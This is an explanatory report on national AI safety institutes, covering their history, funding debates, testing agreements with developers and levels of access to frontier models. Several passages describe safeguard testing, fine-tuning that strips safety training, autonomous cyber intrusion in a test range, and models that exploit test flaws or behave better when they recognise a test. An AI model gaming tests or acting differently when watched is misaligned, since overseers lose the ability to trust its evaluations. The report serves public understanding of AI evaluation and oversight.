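# National AI safety institutes: access to frontier models, work with universities, and funding for talent

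## What a national AI safety institute is

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models for serious risks and advises its government about them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about ten governments now have such a body. The institutes focus mostly on risks that could harm many people at once, such as a model helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or taking long sequences of actions that people struggle to control. Most institutes can test a model and warn about it, but they have no regulatory power and cannot order the company that made it to change it or hold it back.

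In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called the first wave. All three were government bodies, gave technical specialists a central role, and dealt almost entirely with the safety of advanced AI. Araujo and colleagues thought the rest of AI policy, including AI's use in particular industries and its effects on society, was better left to other agencies. Their description dates from October 2024 and fits several later institutes only loosely, so it is more useful as history than for deciding what counts as a safety institute.

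### Regulators, universities, companies and private evaluators

The European Union's AI Office has features of both an institute and a regulator. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and belongs to the same international network as the institutes. But the EU's AI Act also lets it demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, require them to fix problems, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has none of these powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Companies may have other reasons to cooperate, since turning a government away risks stricter rules later. Araujo and colleagues suspected that this risk had helped the institutes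 in their negotiations.

University centres also study the safety of AI models, and some of their research is much like an institute's. But an institute answers to ministers, who set its mandate, and it may see sensitive information from other parts of government that outsiders cannot. Where an institute is based matters less. Singapore's is housed within Nanyang Technological University and still represents the state.

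A company's own safety team works for the employer that hopes to sell the models it tests. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who founded AISI, was referring to this when he said that AI companies should not "mark their own homework". Private evaluators, like the institutes, are separate from the companies. Two of the best known, the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, do much of the same work as the institutes. The field of safety evaluation began with companies and a few non-profits in late 2022 and early 2023, before any institute existed. But private evaluators lack the standing of a government, and Araujo and colleagues argued that independent groups alone could not have kept pace with the industry.

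They also left out the Chinese AI Safety Network, which some writers treat as China's institute, because they counted only state-backed bodies. In 2024 the network linked several Chinese research organisations but had little visible government involvement.

### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The wording goes back to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It places the frontier at models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. (It adds some narrow systems, built for one purpose, if they could cause comparable harm.)

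The definition sets no fixed level of ability, so a model stops meeting it once better ones arrive, which happens fast. The AI Security Institute compared leading closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with leading open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the learned numbers that make them up. On cyber tasks, the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. An institute that studies only frontier models therefore also gets an early look at what anyone may soon be able to download, at least for cyber tasks.

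An evaluation is a test that shows what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model a task and score the result, usually over several attempts because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. Safety evaluations focus on abilities that could do harm, such as hacking or expert knowledge of dangerous biology. In some, testers instead check the safeguards by trying to talk the model out of its refusals and recording how often they succeed.

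A recent example is the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026. AISI wanted to know whether a model could break into a well-defended company network without help. Its staff built an imitation of one, called Zero Energy, for a fictional firm with valuable research, and planted no weakness for the models to find. Each model started on a single computer with a connection to the network but no login. The testers gave it only an objective, which was to obtain the scrambled password, or hash, for the main administrator account in the firm's research division.

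Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

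The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures the models' ability and is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further reservations from AISI's report. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and one standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines meant to block them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably get into any well-defended organisation. The comparison between models seems more reliable than the absolute result, since the older model never reached the goal under the test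 conditions and the newer ones always did.

### From a British taskforce to an international network

Most accounts credit the UK with the idea. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to bring together its work on the most advanced models, and in September renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said on 26 October that the country would set up an AI safety institute. A week later, at the Bletchley Park summit, the taskforce became that institute, with Ian Hogarth still in charge. The United States announced its own institute during the same summit and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024.

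In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. The founding list had eleven members: the European Union, three of its states (France, Germany and Italy), the UK, the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Several of these had no institute yet. South Korea and Canada founded theirs that November, France followed in January 2025, and Australia did not announce one until November 2025. Kenya also joined the network, without giving details of an institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten countries besides the UK have set up similar organisations, but the source they link to for that number is the Seoul announcement, which recorded an agreement rather than ten working institutes.

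The members have since tested models together. In July 2025 they ran an exercise on how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) for leaks of sensitive information and for cyber risks. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and AISI became its coordinator.

The table gives the main institutes in order of founding, with their hosts as of late 2026.

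| Country or union | Institute | Founding date | Host body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
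| European Union | AI Office | 2024 | European Commission |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 (as the Digital Trust Centre, June 2022) | Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
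| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | French government |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announcement) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

Britain's AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and moved the institute closer to his own office. AISI's website still named the old department in December, so the British entry is the most likely to look wrong to a reader who checks it.

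### The new names in London and Washington

The network and both of the institutes that started it have dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute was first. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave the reasons in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on risks that affect security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

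Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which seems to have been mostly true. AISI's published tests in 2024 already covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and ways around safeguards. Kyle ruled out work on fairness and bias, but AISI had hardly done any, and critics were complaining in 2024 that the institutes neglected these subjects. The institute has since also worked on topics outside security in the narrow sense, such as how chatbots change people's political opinions and how many people turn to them for emotional support.

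The American institute has been renamed twice, for different reasons. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. His department also told it to resist foreign rules that the department considered burdensome for American companies. This went further than the British change, because it asked a body that tests the industry's products to also defend the industry's interests.

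The October 2026 name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed an order that President Trump signed in late September. The order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. Researchers normally use that term for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at every mental task, whereas CAISSI tests the models that companies are building now, so the name could easily mislead. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order for now applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already defines as AI, so only the wording has changed.

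### What the institutes do, in 2024 and since

Araujo and colleagues sorted the work of the first wave of institutes into research, standards and cooperation, and found that evaluations were central to all three. Advising governments and exchanging information between countries fit roughly under cooperation. Two years later, these categories still describe the institutes' work fairly well, though the institutes have shifted their emphasis among them.

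In October 2024, only AISI had published much testing. It had also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Japan's institute had said that it would do no research and development itself and planned to draw on methods from abroad. The American institute had detailed plans but little to show in public. It later published reports on particular models, then stopped, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Testing seems to continue, though outsiders see less of the results. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a unit that still evaluates advanced models and has a part in the government's framework for checking them before release.

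In 2024, the British and American institutes were both doing practical research. Britain's AISI was working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The American institute had drafted guidance for developers on how to prevent misuse of their models, which already came close to setting standards.

Standards were then mainly the work of the Americans and the Japanese, who developed voluntary procedures, and the EU, which could tie them to law. AISI had little role, but that is changing. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) commits AISI to publishing details of new international standards in time for a G20 meeting in Miami. The announcement, dated 30 November, also opens AISI's expertise to other countries. In 2024, countries shared expertise mostly through agreements between pairs of governments and through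 a network that had not yet held its first meeting.

In Britain, advice to the government has become much more public. AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The same day, he told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). The channel is less formal in Washington, where the White House has asked CAISSI officials to report to one of its offices. The centre has had no permanent head for months and has published nothing comparable to the British letter.

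## Arguments for and against a government institute

### Early proposals

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), published two years before the first institutes opened, argued that governments knew too little about AI to govern it well. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. Governments already measure inflation and road traffic, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to measure AI too, by testing products on the market and following published research. Officials could pay outsiders for parts of the work but should set the aims and keep the core data and tools themselves. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without this monitoring, AI would keep surprising ministers and push them into "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and companies would fund measurement schemes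 that served their own interests.

Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was more modest than what the institutes became. They wanted governments to examine only what an ordinary customer could get, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal technology.

Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) proposed giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $15 million more for AI than it had in 2023. In a longer memo, Anthropic estimated that NIST needed 22 more posts, which would double its AI staff. The company reasoned that "it's hard to manage what you can't measure" and that the field had no agreed way to measure the risks of general-purpose models. It also expected testing to increase public trust and create a market for certifying AI systems. Anthropic stood to gain from both, so its support is weaker evidence for the idea than a neutral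 party's would be.

In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023), a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader, proposed a much larger body. Their national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, would test advanced models, work out how to control them and eventually become the "brain" of an international regulator. They thought that competition made safety a lower priority for AI companies. They also wrote that "the government cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict", and pointed out that official advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT made headlines.

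Blair and Hague expected Sentinel to fail unless it had a technical leader, strong information security, freedom to hire and act quickly, and enough money to work at the frontier. As a guide to the funding needed, they cited the AI company DeepMind, which had a budget of about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other AI team. They thought a laboratory too small to matter internationally would be worse than none.

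Five months later the British government set out its own plan in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Like Sentinel, it would test the most capable models and do its own research. But it would not be a regulator, declare any model "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Blair and Hague had suggested that the law might eventually oblige companies to hand over their models for testing, but the government kept everything voluntary.

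### The case for an institute

These proposals, and later ones like them, rest on five arguments:

1. A company gains from releasing its model, and outsiders cannot verify the tests it runs on itself. Someone with no stake in the sale should therefore test the model too.
2. Some tests for weapons and cyber risks depend on classified knowledge, which the state cannot hand to companies or universities. The state should therefore run those tests.
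3. Testing a model before release usually requires the developer's agreement, and a government has more to offer or threaten than one professor has. A government body will therefore get access that academics will not.
4. Ministers have to make decisions about AI, but most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that those decisions affect. Ministers therefore need technical advisers who work for the public.
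5. Some safety research is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Companies will therefore spend too little on it, universities cannot afford all of it, and the state should pay for the rest.

The case for testing AI models independently of the companies that make them is hard to dispute. According to the British plan, most evaluations of the most advanced models in 2023 took place inside the companies and followed no common standard. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI has since discovered. But this case supports any independent tester, including a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies. Governments can also have a stake in the results, particularly if they want their own companies to win. Mint's *AI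 oversight*, an opinion column in favour of AISI, praises the institute's lack of commercial conflicts and its distance from Silicon Valley. The American centre can claim only the first of these.

Classified knowledge is a better reason for the body to be part of government. Companies and non-profits also test for cyber and biological risks using public knowledge, so the British plan went too far in claiming that only governments can run evaluations related to national security. The claim fits best where the test would itself reveal a secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives the example of nuclear weapons design. Testers need to know the secret design details to check whether a model can supply them. An intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory could run such a test without a new institute, though it might have few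 people who know how to get the best performance out of a model. AISI has tried to combine the two kinds of expertise, and its interim director came from the post of chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

A government institute seems to get more access to frontier models than an academic would, but it can't count on it. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let AISI test their latest models before release, which they probably wouldn't have promised an academic. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, said six months later that three of the four main developers had not kept this promise for their newest models. AISI has since tested many models early, including GPT-6 Astra.

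Whittlestone and Clark thought that ministers would get better advice if the people measuring AI systems worked close to policymakers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, argues that without early sight of what companies are building, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until after its release. Both arguments assume that decision-makers will use what an institute finds. In 2026 the US government used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the American centre seems to have tested the blocked model days beforehand, but the results had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The Federation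 of American Scientists proposes making a similar role a legal duty for the American centre's director, who would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks.

Blair and Hague wanted this advice to come from experts without conflicts of interest, but they also wanted more input from technology companies and year-long government postings for company staff, because the experts worked in industry. An institute that hires from these companies also has difficulty avoiding conflicts of interest.

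Whittlestone and Clark's account of facial recognition offers a useful precedent for research as a public good. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades showed that commercial systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The project built on a dataset and methods that NIST had developed earlier. In 2019 NIST itself tested more than a hundred systems and also found large differences between demographic groups. Shared tests for frontier models could be useful to many people in the same way. The British plan suggested that a state body could also act as a trusted go-between for developers, a role no single company could fill, because competition law and trade secrets limit what developers can tell each other. But a government can pay for research without employing the researchers. Of the five arguments, only those based on classified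 knowledge and on advice to ministers clearly require government employees.

### No power to stop a release

Critics most often complain that the institutes depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to letting a drug company set the standards for its own medicine while the regulator has no power to refuse approval. It concluded that testing "is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It wanted AISI and other regulators to be able to demand access to models and training data, and to block unsafe releases.

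"Only meaningful" seems to me too strong a description of what has happened, because a developer can act on a warning without an order. It might do so to protect its reputation, or because it didn't know about the flaw.

But a voluntary system is weakest when the company disputes the finding or when a fix would delay a valuable product, and the public most needs protection in those cases.

By 2026 this view had spread well beyond campaigners. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI rules, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop dangerous activity. A year earlier, Anthropic had asked the US government to require testing before release once models reached ASL-3, one of the company's own danger levels, according to *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on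 AI policy* (2025), a forum post summarizing its proposals. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, promised in October 2026 to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

Legal powers would have limits too. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. This might work for an ordinary product, but it has little force over a model that nobody is selling in Britain. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in September 2026, for example, it said that no organisation outside the US had access. Legal powers could also make companies less open, since whatever they volunteered might become grounds for blocking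 a release. One way to reduce this problem is to have the institute test models and give a separate regulator the power to act on the results.

### False reassurance

Some critics worry that an institute could make the public less safe by endorsing weak tests. When AISI changed its name and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, warned against superficial checks that clear military AI systems before they are ready (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). She wanted evaluations kept separate from partnerships with companies. Araujo and colleagues (2024) made a milder criticism, that closeness to industry had been productive but might affect the institutes' impartiality.

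Complete separation from the companies would weaken the institutes, because the companies provide both their early access and many of their staff. The British government's refusal to call any model "safe" partly addresses the problem, but a company can still truthfully tell customers that a government has tested its model, and many of them will hear this as approval. An institute can make that misunderstanding less likely by publishing what it tested and what it had no chance to test.

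The tests themselves have weaknesses. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that developers can train a model on the test questions, and that a small update may change how the model behaves, so a result for one version may not hold for the version people use. Safety also depends on the product and its setting, which a test of the model alone leaves out. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes the institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, who thought evaluations useful but warned policymakers to be wary of basing decisions on them. The British plan had already acknowledged that evaluations might miss some of a model's abilities. These weaknesses are a good reason to distrust a test that finds no problems, but they apply equally to private and university testers, so they are hardly an argument against a government institute in particular.

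### Too narrow, or too worried about risk

AISI's founding plan defined safety more broadly than the institute does now. Its four priorities for evaluation included effects on society, such as discrimination and damage to democracy. After the government dropped bias from the institute's remit in 2025, Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called it "simply incorrect" to treat bias and transparency as separate from safe AI. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports the government's reply that the institute's job was to deal with the most serious risks.

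Others thought that it spent too much time on risk of any kind. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AI Safety Institute Rebrand*

 statement of February 2025 called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people put AI to use. One body could hardly satisfy both sets of critics. Specialising is reasonable if somebody else covers what the institute leaves out, and here Full Fact has the better of the argument. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described AISI as the only well-resourced institute of its kind, so a subject that it drops may not find an equally capable home elsewhere.

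### Duplicating other people's work

Universities already study AI safety, and standards bodies already write technical standards. To avoid overlap, the British plan limited the institute to research that companies and academics could not or did not do. Blair and Hague proposed going further by closing the AI side of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, to pay for Sentinel.

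Some duplication is valuable. If a company reports that its model can't help with a cyberattack, an outside tester is there to repeat the test. Duplication is wasteful when the institute pays for research that a university would have done anyway, and worse if the institute hires away the academics who would have done it.

### Private evaluators and university grants

A government that accepts the need for independent testing could still pay private evaluators to do it. They can specialise and work for several governments at once, and ministers have less control over what the evaluators publish. This last advantage became more important in June 2026, when the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer.

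An evaluator that depends on fees from developers has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can choose a different evaluator next time. Whittlestone and Clark anticipated a similar problem in 2021, and noted that projects at think tanks and companies may not last as long as work that the law requires of governments. Public funding would solve much of the problem, but officials would still need enough technical knowledge to choose a good evaluator and notice a bad one.

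A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would combine private auditing with government oversight. Frontier developers would have to have a licensed private auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations, and the government centre would license and oversee the auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had not formally introduced the bill when Transformer described it. Under this design, more private testing would give the public body more to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, which would have a similar effect because someone would have to decide who counts as independent.

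Direct grants to universities are a stronger alternative to an institute for research than for testing. They let many groups try different ideas, publish openly and train students, and it is unclear whether an institute would produce more useful research for the same money. But most academics cannot use classified information, and few have early access to models or enough computing power to study them at full scale. Grant holders also cannot easily drop a project when a minister needs an answer quickly. Whittlestone and Clark expected a mixed arrangement to work best, with officials choosing the questions and outside researchers doing much of the work. The government would still need a technical team, but it could be smaller than one that did all the work itself.

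### Countries with no frontier developer

Few countries with an institute have a company that builds frontier models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* counts Britain among those that don't, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A country without such a company has less influence over developers, and another government may also help decide what it gets to see.

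In September 2026, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from AISI until American officials had examined them. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He never confirmed a wider loss of access, but he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

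The episode supports both sides. Even the best-funded institute in the world could not guarantee its access to the models. But Britain's established testing team and relationship with Washington probably helped it regain that access, which a country with no testers would have had little reason to request.

However, a national institute can add much without early access. Whittlestone and Clark's original programme needs only what a customer can buy, so a small country could test the AI products that its hospitals and schools use and record the harm they cause. An ally is unlikely to do this for it. Araujo and colleagues noted that the discussion in India centred on health, education and agriculture, which the British and American institutes mostly do not cover. A national institute can also download open-weight models and test them without permission. These models trail the closed frontier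 models by only months, at least on cyber tasks, so the results would not be very out of date.

For the most dangerous abilities, relying on an ally's institute can be enough if the ally tests the models that matter, shares its results quickly and in detail, and has no strong reason to play down what it finds. The country also needs a few officials who can understand the results and explain them to ministers. Outsiders can't easily rely on the American centre while it publishes nothing, unless they have a private arrangement with it. Britain's institute is more open and has offered its expertise to other governments, but it can't share findings about a model it wasn't allowed to test. It is therefore safer to rely on several allies than on one.

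Blair and Hague's warning about underfunded laboratories suggests that a small country should not build a miniature AISI. The warning applies less to a small team that checks other institutes' findings and tests AI in the settings where the country's citizens use it. The American institute had about a dozen staff in 2024. Full pre-release testing becomes worth the cost when the country can offer developers something they cannot easily get from the British or American institutes, such as rare expertise in a particular risk or in its people's languages.

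## Access to frontier models and its limits

### From agreement to report

The British and American institutes have no legal right to see an unreleased model, so they need an agreement with its developer before they can test it. The American institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both were memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do but usually aren't legally binding. NIST said in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks.

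In May 2026 the American institute, by then called CAISI, reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to follow the commerce secretary's instructions and the government's AI Action Plan. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Agreements of this kind are easy to adapt as the technology changes, but they are also easy to weaken after a change of government. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a minimum testing period or a penalty for handing over a model late.

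The developer then gives the testers access to the model, usually through its own servers rather than by sending them a copy. NIST reported that companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Testers may also need help from the company's engineers. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how a filter works can save time by looking for its weak points instead of guessing. This also makes the test harder on the safeguards than most real attacks would be, since most attackers don't have these details.

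In the US, specialists from across the government can join a model evaluation, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials with expertise in AI and national security. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

The institutes report their results to the developer. In 2024 the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two institutes have since helped both companies find and fix weaknesses. Telling a company privately gives it time to fix a problem before criminals learn about it. It also lets the company see unfavorable findings before the public does and dispute their wording.

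For this reason the agreement should settle in advance what the institute may publish. AISI's December 2026 report on the GPT-6 Astra models shows how much can be published, including success rates, running times, costs and known faults in the test. Since the American centre stopped publishing its assessments, outsiders often can't tell whether a model did well, did badly or was never tested. An institute could always disclose how long it had and what kind of access it got, even while keeping the weaknesses secret.

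### Levels of access

Two institutes can say they tested a model before release and mean very different things. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a three-level scale of access from earlier work by Charnock and colleagues. The report was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

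Black-box access, the lowest level, lets testers send the model inputs and read its outputs, with only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and often permission to train the model a little further. White-box access covers everything: the weights, the training data and the company's internal documents.

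The scale measures how much of a model testers can see and change. It gives little information about whether the safeguards are on, which matters at least as much for tests of dangerous abilities. The table therefore separates six kinds of access, which a developer can combine.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, safeguards on | What an ordinary customer can get, and how well the safeguards resist attack | The testers' working attacks could leak |
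| Product safeguards removed | What the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards | A stolen login gives a criminal the unrestricted model |
| Visible reasoning | How the model seems to have reached its answer, and whether it noticed the test | A rival could use the reasoning to train a copy |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little extra training brings out hidden abilities or undoes refusals | A tester or intruder could plant lasting harmful behaviour |
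| Weights | What happens inside the model as it works | Whoever copies the file can keep and run the model |
| Documents on training | Whether the model trained on the test questions, and how far to trust the company's own tests | A rival could learn how to build a similar model |

When a model with its safeguards on fails to write a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or was stopped by the safeguards. Removing the product safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests, makes a failure better evidence of inability. But the model may still refuse because of its training, which developers can't simply switch off.

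Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples the tester chooses, can get around this. Hurel and colleagues cite a project that cheaply undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2. Fine-tuning is also the closest testers can get to imitating a thief who has stolen the weights and can alter them at will.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. The full version can reveal that a model passed a test by exploiting a flaw in the test, or that it identified the situation as a possible test and behaved better than usual. But the full version can't rule out either behavior, because it may omit what influenced the answer.

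Hurel and colleagues think that white-box access, which includes access to a model's weights, probably produces the most accurate risk assessments. They draw on Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that black-box tests cover only the inputs that testers think of and can mislead them about why a model behaved as it did. Access to the weights would help most with questions such as whether a model is hiding an intention, which its outputs may never show. It would add much less to AISI's Zero Energy test, where the testers could watch the model try to break in. An institute gains little by asking for the weights unless it has the powerful computers and rare specialists needed to learn from them.

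The RUSI report rates each kind of access as a high, medium or low risk for several types of harm. Theft of the model is a high risk when testers can read the weights. It is a medium risk even when they can only send questions, because someone could train an imitation on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this in 2025. Access to training data creates a high risk that a rival will rebuild the model, because the data shows how the developer made it.

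Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's weights the most dangerous kind of access, because a hidden fault could affect every later user. This risk arises only if the altered model reaches customers. A developer can avoid most of the danger by giving testers a separate copy in a closed environment, which their report recommends for fine-tuning, and deleting the copy afterwards.

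These ratings come from discussions with 39 experts, and the report describes them as indicative. Google supported the project. The report covers private evaluators and independent researchers rather than government regulators. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the real incidents they cite involve customers, employees, contractors or criminals, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often evaluators cause it. A government institute may have better security than a small non-profit, but it would be a more attractive target for foreign spies, particularly if it held several companies' models.

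### Vetted staff and university researchers

Developers and governments have good reasons to limit deeper access to a few vetted people. A frontier model is an expensive trade secret, and a version without safeguards could help a criminal directly. The institute's findings are also dangerous, since a list of working attacks is as useful to an attacker as to the developer. Classified tests require security clearance.

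In the best-known failure of restricted access, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had no way to recall it. Approval alone is therefore weak protection if each approved person can download a copy.

The RUSI report lists several ways to limit what a tester can take. The developer can keep the model in an environment that blocks downloads, use logins that expire automatically, and restrict each project to the tools it needs. The developer and the evaluator can jointly screen staff and review session records. Expiry dates are easy to neglect, but without them a thief could use an account that nobody closed after a test.

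Hurel and colleagues suggest giving evaluators different tiers of access according to their clearance or the scope of their work. A version for universities could have three tiers:

1. Any academic with a genuine research project could test the public model's safeguards without fear of losing their account.
2. Approved projects could study the model's full reasoning and word probabilities, and do some fine-tuning, on computers that the developer or the institute controls.
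3. Academics on secondment to the institute could work with unrestricted models, weights and classified tests after passing the same checks as its staff.

Much academic research would fit the first two tiers. In some cases the academic could write a test, send it to the institute and get the scores back, without any direct access to the model. This would be cheap and fairly secure, but someone at the institute would have to run the test, and the academic couldn't follow up a strange result without asking the institute again.

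The third tier suits fewer people, because academics build their careers on publications and a secondee might spend a year on work they can never publish. Nationality could be another obstacle, since the American export controls of June 2026 applied to foreigners living in the US, many of whom work at American universities.

The institute or an independent panel should choose the projects according to published criteria, because a developer that chose them could turn away its critics. The developer could still object on security grounds, but it should have to give a reason.

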